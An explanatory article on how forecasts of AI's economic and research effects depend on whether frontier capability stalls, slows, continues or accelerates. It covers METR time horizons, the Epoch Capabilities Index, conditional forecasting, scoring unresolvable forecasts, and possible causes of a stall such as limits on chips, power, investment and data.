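# Stalled or continued AI progress: how forecasts of AI's effects depend on the course of its capabilities

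## What it means for AI progress to stall, slow, continue or speed up

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to research, mathematics or the economy depend on assumptions about how capable AI systems will become, and forecasters often leave those assumptions unstated. One common forecast is that people will still have to check AI's work. This is hardly controversial as a claim about the systems of December 2026, which make mistakes that somebody has to catch. It is a much stronger claim about the systems of 2030. It might be based on law or custom, in which case it would hold however good AI becomes, since a regulator can still insist on a human signature. More often it is based on the assumption that AI systems will keep making errors that only people can find. That assumption is fairly safe if the systems stay about as good as they are, but it needs an argument if they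 keep improving, because they may also get better at finding errors.

To state the hidden condition one needs a few terms. *Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, and the *frontier* is the group of most capable AI systems in existence at a given date. Frontier capability can take one of four courses:

- In a *stall* (or plateau) it barely rises for a lasting period, whatever the cause.
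- In a *slowdown* it still rises, but at a clearly lower rate than before.
- Under *continued improvement* it keeps rising at about its recent rate.
- In an *acceleration* the rate itself increases.

A stall could result from a training method that stops yielding improvements, a shortage of chips or a legal ban on larger models. The definition treats these causes alike because each would leave people with the same systems to work with. A few months without a new release would not count as a stall.

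These courses describe what AI can do, not how many people use it. *Diffusion*, the spread of existing systems into use, can continue for years after capability stops rising, as firms that had ignored a tool adopt it and reorganize their work around it. New customers and better models both increase revenue. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. They rightly kept that figure separate from their evidence on capability.

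Prices are no better a guide. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 recording about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Wiblin noted that the rent on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December 2025, although better chips were on the market and models were improving quickly. Wiblin thought demand had probably outrun supply. Spending is an input, and the attempts it funds to raise capability can fail. Wiblin put AI investment in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion.

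### Two measures of the frontier

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. To estimate task lengths, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent, which is a model with tools and a program that lets it work in many steps, tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which shows the chance of success falling as the human time grows. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

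The two hours in a two-hour horizon are therefore the time a person would take, and the agent is usually several times faster on tasks that it completes. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, and is not 50% on each. In METR's example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are also for a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code, and an employee who knew it well might need far less time.

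METR reports the growth of horizons as a doubling time because that growth has been roughly exponential. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d). For example, a four-hour horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year, reaching 32 hours. If progress stalls, the horizon is still four hours after a year. The other two rows of the table use rates chosen for illustration.

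| Course | Assumed doubling time | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | none | 4 hours |
| Slowdown | 8 months | about 11 hours |
| Continued improvement | 4 months | 32 hours |
| Acceleration | 4 months at first, each doubling a quarter shorter than the one before | about 110 hours |

A steady doubling counts as continued improvement, even though the first doubling adds only 4 hours and the third adds 16. Growth by a fixed 28 hours every year would count as a slowdown. The accelerating case cannot continue for long, because it would require infinitely many doublings within 16 months.

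The recent rate of progress depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6, and one of 89 days by about 17. If horizons doubled every 131 days from now on, one forecaster could call it an acceleration compared with the rate since 2019, and another could call it a slowdown compared with the rate since 2024.

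The doubling time is nonetheless more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every human time too long by the same factor also makes every horizon too long by that factor, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's does not change. An error that grew with the length of the task would not cancel out, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to rule out one such error, which would arise if stronger professionals took on the harder tasks.

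The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. The research group Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate, all together, a capability C for each AI model and a difficulty D and slope a for each benchmark. An AI model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A good result on a benchmark on which other strong models do badly counts for more than a good result on an easy one, and Epoch can compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

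Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another, and the scale has no maximum, but a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rough rate, a doubling every four months would appear as a gain of about 15 points a year, and a stall as a flat line. Commenters on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* said that the time horizon has a concrete meaning but a narrow scope, while the ECI has a broad scope but a less concrete meaning.

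The ECI shows one clear change in the pace of progress so far, an acceleration. By Wiblin's reading, the frontier rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 until September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) arrived, and two to three times as fast after that.

It is disputed whether another acceleration is under way. METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that scores on the company's own version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's wider conclusions. Faster progress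 at one company also doesn't show that the frontier is accelerating. A pseudonymous November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and in Anthropic's by a similar factor in late 2025. On that account, Anthropic matched the frontier's existing pace, and the frontier itself has accelerated only once.

### Hard cases

False alarms about a stall come most often from benchmarks near their maximum score. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, the score stops rising even if capability keeps improving. METR's measure had this problem in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly. METR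 later labelled all readings above 16 hours unreliable. More questions would help, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test maker with a fixed number of them has to choose between bunching them at one difficulty, which detects changes only there, and spreading them out, which gives a noisy reading everywhere.

Suppose instead that a company sells last year's best performance at a tenth of the price. The frontier has not moved, so this is compatible with a stall, though diffusion will probably speed up. Ten attempts now cost what one did, and Wiblin points out that repeated attempts can rescue tasks on which an agent succeeds only some of the time. If each attempt has an independent, even chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Someone or something still has to pick out the good attempt, and extra attempts don't help where the agent always fails.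 The lower price lets a buyer on a fixed budget do more, but it doesn't raise capability in the sense used here, which is what a buyer who could always afford ten attempts can get done.

Progress in mathematics but not in physical work is harder to classify, because the word "frontier" suggests a single line. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows why no single index can capture such differences. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on a benchmark of hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so one scale cannot rank both people and models. It is therefore sensible to name the domain when describing a stall. If AI went on proving theorems while robots got no better at wiring houses, progress would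 have stalled only in physical work. That stall would matter to a forecast about electricians but not to one about mathematicians, and METR's software tasks would not detect it.

Better tools around an unchanged model raise capability if they let the best system do something it could not do before. METR saw a small effect of this kind when it moved its tests from one software framework to another. On the same tasks, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and METR found the drop in o3's task scores statistically significant. If new tools only bring ordinary users up to what experts already get from the model, that is diffusion. Toolmakers could keep getting more out of the last model for some time, so "no better model is ever built" is a slightly weaker condition than a stall.

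A model can become more capable without a lower pretraining loss. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then give it practice on tasks, with rewards for success (reinforcement learning). Pretraining loss measures errors in prediction and does not account for the practice stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss can also overstate progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Growth in time horizons has sped up much less. Their doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, according to a figure from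 The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, compared with about four months earlier in the year.

The frontier also includes models that companies have built but not released, because it is defined by what exists. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group's evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026. Other outsiders see the frontier late, so a company that stopped releasing models would seem to have stalled even if its internal models were still improving. A company that had stalled could hide it for a while by releasing its older internal models one at a time.

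### The date and level of a stall

A scenario in which AI progress stalls needs a date, because the date fixes the level at which capability stays. A stall in August 2025 would not have seemed absurd at the time. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which the public saw as a flop, although Wiblin observes that it was exactly on trend. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that month that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but had brought no very large jumps. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes using its revised tasks. If capability had stopped there, people would have been left with the kind of agents that the programmer Andrej Karpathy was still calling "slop" in October.

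AI capabilities were far higher by December 2026. METR had by then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, Faisal reports. If a work week is 40 hours, that is about eleven times GPT-5's horizon, or three and a half doublings in about fifteen months. AI systems also settle open problems in mathematics. They are weaker at work that calls for judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

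AI seems less capable in everyday work, which is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Requests that nobody could have fulfilled may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

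How much work people would still have to check after a stall depends on when it happens. After a stall in August 2025, they would have kept checking almost any software job longer than a few hours, because no system could be trusted with it. After a stall in December 2026, they would still have to decide whether a research plan was worth pursuing and look over a good deal of messy office work, but they would have much less reason to read every line of code or every proof that a computer can verify.

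## How a forecast depends on which course AI takes

Nobody knows whether AI progress will stall, slow, continue or speed up, so anyone who forecasts its effects has to allow for all four courses. A *conditional forecast* gives an outcome on the assumption that a stated condition holds, for instance that progress stalls. An *unconditional forecast* averages over all the conditions, weighted by their probabilities. If O is the outcome and C₁ to C₄ are the courses, exactly one of which will occur, then

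P(O) = P(C₁) × P(O | C₁) + P(C₂) × P(O | C₂) + P(C₃) × P(O | C₃) + P(C₄) × P(O | C₄)

where P(O | C₁) is the probability of the outcome given the first course. This is the law of total probability, and the same sum works for averages.

Suppose a forecaster considers only two courses for AI. She gives a stall a 40 percent chance and expects the economy to grow by 2 percent a year if it happens. She gives continued improvement a 60 percent chance and expects 10 percent growth. Her average forecast is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 percent, a rate she does not expect on either course. A finance ministry that budgeted for 6.8 percent growth would run badly short of revenue in a stall.

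Her median can mislead too. It is 10 percent because she gives that outcome more than half of her probability. If she raised the chance of a stall from 40 to 51 percent, her mean would fall slightly, to 5.9 percent, but her median would drop to 2 percent. A range of 2 to 10 percent does not help much either, since someone who thought 6 percent most likely might give the same range. The forecaster would do better to report both forecasts and the probability of each.

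A mean is still the right number for some purposes, such as pricing a bet that pays in proportion to growth. Even then, she has to calculate the outcome of each branch before averaging. Ten years of growth at the mean rate of 6.8 percent would make the economy 1.93 times as large, but the average of her two branches after ten years is 2.04 times, because growth in the fast branch compounds.

Averaging also smooths out sudden changes. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI will push ten percent of workers out of the labor force in a single year of the 2030s, but considers each year of the decade equally likely. The average forecast for the labor force falls by one point a year, which looks like a gentle decline. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, noticed that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but smooth, fairly flat economic trends.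 Cunningham pointed out that uncertainty about the pace of progress and disagreement among forecasters could produce such curves even if many forecasters expected dramatic effects.

Some forecasts are conditional but not labelled that way. According to Cunningham, most academic forecasts of AI's economic effects assume that AI will not improve. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.06 percent a year and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's of 1 percent, both from 2024, extrapolate from the capabilities of existing systems. They are forecasts for a stall in about 2024, and anyone who reads them as unconditional is assuming that the stall is certain.

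### Four kinds of dependence

Some forecasts hold whichever course AI takes. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) discusses jobs that a society may keep for people even when machines could do them, such as priest and judge. "Criminal courts will still have human judges in 2035" is a forecast of this kind if it is based on what citizens want rather than on AI being bad at law. It could still be wrong, because much better AI might change what citizens want.

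Other claims come true later if progress falters. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated this delay for METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Finding better algorithms also requires computation to run experiments. Since computation and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computation grows half as fast, horizons take twice as long to double. They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, under which the growth of computation slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder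 milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need happen during the slowdown.

Those dates are already outdated, because they assume a doubling time of seven months, about twice as long as the recent one. The present horizon is about a work week, so a one-month horizon is only about two doublings away. The proportional rule may still hold, but it depends on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that a shortage of computation, not of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. If AI researchers could improve algorithms quickly without more computation, a slowdown in computation would matter much less.

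A slowdown would delay a one-month horizon, and a permanent stall would prevent it. Forecasts about use depend less on further progress. Most accountants could come to use AI every day even during a permanent stall, though probably later than if the tools kept improving and reluctant firms adopted them as a result.

In a third group of claims, the course of AI changes the size of the predicted effect but not its direction. AI will probably add something to economic output on any course, since even in a stall many firms have yet to adopt systems that would help them. The estimates of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel show how small the addition might be if capabilities stay fixed. By contrast, Cunningham cites Epoch AI's GATE model, in which AI automates all work and world output grows tenfold by 2034. Part of this gap comes from differences in the models' economic assumptions rather than in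 the course of AI.

Some claims reverse depending on how far AI progresses, and "AI will raise wages" may be one of them. In Korinek and Suh's model, producing anything takes many small tasks of differing complexity, and machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also displaces workers, which lowers them. With a fixed stock of capital, wages first rise and then fall as the threshold moves up. Wages collapse once machines can do every task, because a worker then earns no more than the capital that could do the same work.

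In their simulations, wages rise forever if some tasks always remain too complex for machines and automation advances at a steady pace. If machines take over all tasks within five or twenty years, output grows far faster but wages collapse. In another simulation, a burst of automation lowers wages even though many hard tasks remain, and wages recover only after enough capital accumulates to make labor scarce again. If that is right, a stall soon after such a burst could begin with low wages, and workers' prospects would depend on when progress stopped as well as whether it did.

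One way to test how much a forecast depends on AI progress is to ask whether it would still come true on time if no model better than those of December 2026 were ever built. Prices would still fall, firms would still adopt the models, toolmakers would still improve the software around them, and legislatures would still pass laws. Under these conditions, the forecast that AI will complete a year-long software project unaided by 2032 would probably fail, because better tools alone would have to increase the length of project AI can complete about fiftyfold, from one week to a year. The forecast that most accountants will use AI every week by 2032 would probably still come true.

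The forecast that people will still have to check AI's work would hold if AI progress stalled, but it might fail if models improved. Forecasters therefore have to consider each question twice, once supposing that capability stalls and once supposing that it keeps rising at its recent rate. Arguments about scaling and chips matter to the forecast only if the two answers differ, in which case the forecaster should state which course the forecast assumes and how probable that course is.

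### What two forecasters disagree about

Suppose that the invented forecaster is called Ana and has three colleagues.

| Forecaster | Chance of a stall | Growth in a stall | Growth if progress continues | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 2% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Ben | 85% | 2% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Carla | 40% | 2% | 4% | 3.2% |
| Dev | 85% | 2% | 4% | 2.3% |

Ana and Ben make the same forecast for each course AI might take. Their overall forecasts differ only because Ben thinks a stall is much more likely, so they should debate whether AI will stall. Ana and Carla agree on how likely a stall is, but Carla thinks that power shortages, regulation and slow adoption would hold growth down however good the models became, so their debate should be about economics. Ben and Carla give the same overall forecast by coincidence. If new models convinced everyone that progress would continue,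 Ben would move to 10 percent and Carla only to 4.

Anyone can find the source of a disagreement like this by asking for the separate numbers and swapping them one at a time. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends a similar exercise, in which a forecaster uses another person's breakdown of a question but fills in her own probabilities. If Ben adopts Ana's chance of a stall, he arrives at her 6.8 percent, so their whole disagreement comes from that number. Ana and Dev differ in two numbers, and how much of the gap each explains depends on the order of the swaps. Whichever number Ana changes first accounts for 3.6 points, and the other accounts for only 0.9. Once she thinks a stall is very likely, what she expects without one has little effect on her forecast.

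Public debates often conflate disagreements about capability with disagreements about diffusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reduces the argument about AI and jobs to two disputes, one about the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption, the other about how many new jobs AI will create. The first dispute covers both capability and diffusion, so its "patient" camp can include people who think the technology is near its limits and people who think companies change slowly. A much better model should make the first group reconsider their forecasts, but it might barely change the second group's.

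Cunningham has argued that experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about the economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking economists and others for forecasts, both with and without an assumed pace of progress. They then measured how much each source of uncertainty contributed to the variance, or spread, of the answers. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about what would happen at a given pace accounted for 16.1 percent of the variance, and disagreement about the pace for only 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty.

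This counts against Cunningham, but less heavily than the two percentages suggest. People who expect the pace of AI to make only a modest difference to growth can disagree about the pace without disagreeing much about growth. If the economists had shared Ana's conditional forecasts, the same disagreement about AI would have led to far more disagreement about growth. Karger and colleagues also concede that two respondents may have pictured "rapid" progress differently, in which case some of the 16.1 percent is really disagreement about AI. They add that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations.

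### Why "if progress stalls" is ambiguous

Ana's forecast of 2 percent growth if AI stalls is itself an average. Suppose she divides her 40 percent chance of a stall into 15 points for a financial crash that cuts off investment, 20 for a technical limit and 5 for an international treaty. If she expects growth of 0.5 percent after a crash, 3 percent after a technical limit and 2.5 percent under a treaty, the weighted average is 2 percent.

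The cause of a stall matters because it is evidence about other things that affect the forecast. A crash would depress growth even if AI didn't cause it, and firms short of cash would delay adopting systems they could already buy. A technical limit might instead speed up adoption by moving money from training new models to using old ones. A treaty would suggest that something had frightened governments, and its terms might restrict existing systems too. So Ana should forecast 2 percent if she hears only that progress has stalled, then revise that forecast if she learns why.

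Learning of a stall is therefore different from causing one. A legislator who wants to know how a treaty would affect growth should not use Ana's 2 percent, which is so low mainly because of crashes. Even the 2.5 percent may mislead, because it applies to cases where governments agree to a treaty, and they may mostly do so after AI has caused a disaster that would have hurt growth even without a treaty.

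Statisticians write P(O | S) for the probability of an outcome given that one observes S, and P(O | do(S)) for its probability if someone brings S about. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. They are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk only a little, if at all.

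A common cause can mislead forecasters in the same way. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical market on whether the United States will suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton becomes president. If Kim Jong-Un stayed in power, both her election and an attack would be more likely, so the market price would link them even if electing Clinton did nothing to provoke an attack. Similarly, a financial crash could both stall AI progress and lower growth, which would link the two even if the stall did nothing to slow growth.

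An investor who reads that progress has stalled needs the observational probability, while a government considering whether to stop it needs the causal one. The two are especially hard to separate for research automation, which is both an effect of better AI and a cause of it.

### Scoring a forecast when its condition never occurs

Forecasters normally learn how good they are by comparing their forecasts with what happened. One common scoring rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who gave 70 percent to an event that then happened scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The rule is *strictly proper*, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe.

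If progress continues, however, nobody will see how fast the economy would have grown in a stall. Ana's forecast of 10 percent growth and her probability of a stall can then be checked against what happens, but her forecast of 2 percent growth in a stall can't. Being right about continued progress would not show that she was right about a stall.

Conditional prediction markets deal with this by cancelling bets if the condition fails. In Dynomight's example, a trader pays 12 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, and gets the 12 cents back if the bet is cancelled. Traders therefore need to think only about what would happen if the condition held. But they have little reason to correct a silly price when the condition is very unlikely, because they will probably get their money back.

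Using the prices to make a decision creates a further difficulty. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the obvious design, which has one conditional market for each available action and a rule that picks the action with the best forecast. Traders in such a market cannot always profit by being honest. Dynomight shows why with an example in which someone will flip only one of two coins, the one whose contracts trade at the higher price. A contract pays a dollar if its coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Coin A is the better bet for a single flip, yet a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall, B won't be flipped, and the trader will get a refund, but if they discover that it always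 lands heads, the trader wins.

The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed governing by such markets ("futarchy"), replied that prices will settle at whichever conditional estimate wins bets, and that decision-makers should want that estimate. Another commenter argued that the coin example works only for bids that don't cause the flip. On that view, the market may still pick the best action, but its prices for unlikely actions remain unreliable, and so would its price for an unlikely stall in AI progress.

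One remedy is to choose at random, giving actions with better forecasts a higher probability, so that any forecast may be tested. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision-maker must then sometimes take an action that looks worse. No government would sign or reject an AI treaty at random, and nobody can randomize whether AI reaches a technical limit. The paper proposes scoring forecasters on a proxy that people can observe whatever happens. As a proxy for growth if AI progress stalls, a forecaster might predict how much more work firms will get in 2028 from models already on sale in 2026.

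Forecasters can also tie a distant question to nearer events. For *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters with strong records then estimated the probability of each nearer event, and the probability of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects to update on learning the answer. An event that would greatly change a forecast but will almost certainly never happen therefore ranks low.

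On a standardized version of this measure, questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. This result comes from only eight forecasters, and the measure shows how far they expect to change their forecasts, not whether those changes would be justified. By 2030, however, researchers can score the nearer forecasts and check whether the forecasters changed their minds as they had said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the conditional pairs to public forecasting, with an end date of 2100.

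The choice of nearer events also depends on who is forecasting. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the questions most informative to people worried about AI mostly differed from those most informative to skeptics. The worried group cared most about alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. Likewise, someone forecasting a stall who asks only about benchmarks may find nothing that would change the mind of a colleague whose doubts are about adoption.

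For questions that no event can settle, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* advocates *reciprocal scoring*, in which top forecasters earn points for predicting each other's judgments. This rewards careful thought if everyone expects the others to think carefully, but it cannot expose an error they all share. Some newer markets also pay out without waiting for the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that traders in these markets will be truthful only if they share the same prior beliefs, which people who argue about AI clearly do not.

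Forecasters can at least check that their own numbers fit together. Ana cannot consistently expect 2 percent in a stall, 10 percent otherwise and 12 percent overall. She also cannot be almost certain of her overall figure while giving substantial probability to two very different branches. Karger and colleagues found that 11 to 21 percent of economists' answers, depending on the question, failed a test of this second kind because the overall forecast was too narrow for the probability and spread the same person had given to rapid progress. Some of these failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

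## Why progress might stall, and how a stall would be recognised

Ana's overall forecast depends heavily on the 40 percent chance she gives to a stall, so she needs reasons for that number. AI has improved because companies have used more computation and employed more researchers, who have found better algorithms. Most arguments for a stall are that one of these inputs, or something it depends on, will run short.

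Two expert assessments disagree about how serious the shortages are. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that every major input can keep growing on trend until 2030. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), whose expert panel assesses the state of AI every five years, published its third report in November 2026. As Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes it, the panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling (using ever more computation and data) and thinks that scaling is now short of good new data and too expensive. The panel still expects gains from better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning, and does not predict a stall.

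### Chips, power and money

The computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025, on hardware costing around $200 billion, or nearly 1 percent of US GDP. The world's stock of leading AI chips grows more slowly, by a factor of 2.3 a year. Training computation can grow faster than the stock for now because a frontier training run uses only about 2.5 percent of it. But if training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, that share will nearly double each year, and a single run would need every leading AI chip after about five and a half years. Companies would reach the limit sooner because they compete for chips and need them to serve customers.

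*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a fuller version of the chip argument. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, until recently used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. By switching that capacity to AI chips, it could increase their output much faster than total chip production. AI chips now take up about half of the advanced capacity, so their share can double only once more. To grow output further, TSMC will then have to build new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks this could limit growth in chip production to 20 percent a year from 2029. If each year's chips are also 30 percent better, computation grows by a factor of 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3).

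Two estimates imply that progress would then slow severely but not stall. 80,000 Hours estimates that two years' worth of progress would take three to five years. The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues implies a larger slowdown. If computation has been tripling each year and now grows by only 50% a year, its exponential growth rate falls by a factor of ln 3 / ln 1.5, or 2.7. A time horizon that doubled every four months would then double every eleven, and would take about five years to grow from a work week to a work year, instead of just under two.

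The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its implications on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. On a logarithmic scale, horizons rose with computation in roughly a straight line, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families. The line flattened somewhat at the top. Most of the flattening may come from how the largest models were trained, because correcting for this improved the fit to 95 percent, but Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the result as decisive.

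Their model also implies that progress would slow to a stall over several years if computation stopped growing entirely. They assume that algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the computation available for experiments, λ measures how much experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E stays constant, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, a doubling that took six months would be followed by one that took a year and then one that took two years.

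More spending could ease some of these limits. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, according to 80,000 Hours, and could invest far more if a lack of chips were the only thing keeping AI companies from trillions of dollars in revenue. Spending could also ease the limit on electricity. If chip sales merely hold steady, AI will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would take 40 percent or more. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the present price. They may find it harder to get permission to build. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Constantin reports.

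All of this assumes that investors keep funding AI. The AI100 panel found that spending on data centers and chips had surpassed earlier investment booms, but that the benefits did not yet show in economic statistics or corporate returns. It concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way." Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 percent of US stock market gains in 2025, so a loss of confidence in AI would hurt many people who don't think of themselves as AI investors.

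Revenue is growing fast enough to make a financial collapse avoidable. 80,000 Hours puts the annualized revenue of frontier AI at about $100 billion and its growth in 2026 at 5.5-fold, while Epoch AI based its projection on threefold growth. Revenue would pass this year's AI investment of perhaps $600 billion in about a year at the faster rate, and in about 20 months at the slower one. Revenue isn't profit, and investment will rise in the meantime. Still, the panel judged present returns, and investors are betting on future ones. They would have good reason to stop investing if models stopped improving, so a financial collapse may be as much a consequence of a stall as a cause.

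A collapse could also come from outside the industry. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of the chipmaker TSMC's factories. 80,000 Hours expects that companies would keep improving AI for a while on the chips they already had, and that new factories elsewhere could restore some supply within a couple of years. If so, even a war over Taiwan might not stall progress permanently.

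### Data and falling returns

Epoch AI and the AI100 panel agree that good human-written text is getting scarce. The datasets used to train general-purpose models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI calculates that developers could exhaust publicly available text before 2027. It expects images, video and *synthetic data*, which AI models generate, to fill the gap. In an example of synthetic data from 80,000 Hours, a developer gives a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, and trains the next model on them. Because the developer checks the answers, the next model learns mostly from good reasoning and can solve harder problems, which yield more training data. This method can replace scarce text in mathematics and programming, but it is much less clear what would replace it in subjects where answers are hard to check.

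Another argument for a stall is that extra computation yields less and less improvement. In one sense this has always been true. *Scaling laws* are observed regularities that relate a model's prediction errors to the computation used to train it, and under them each further steady drop in error takes a multiple of the computation used before. Progress has been steady because computation has grown exponentially. Errors falling more slowly than the laws predict would be a new development, and Epoch AI found little public evidence of it.

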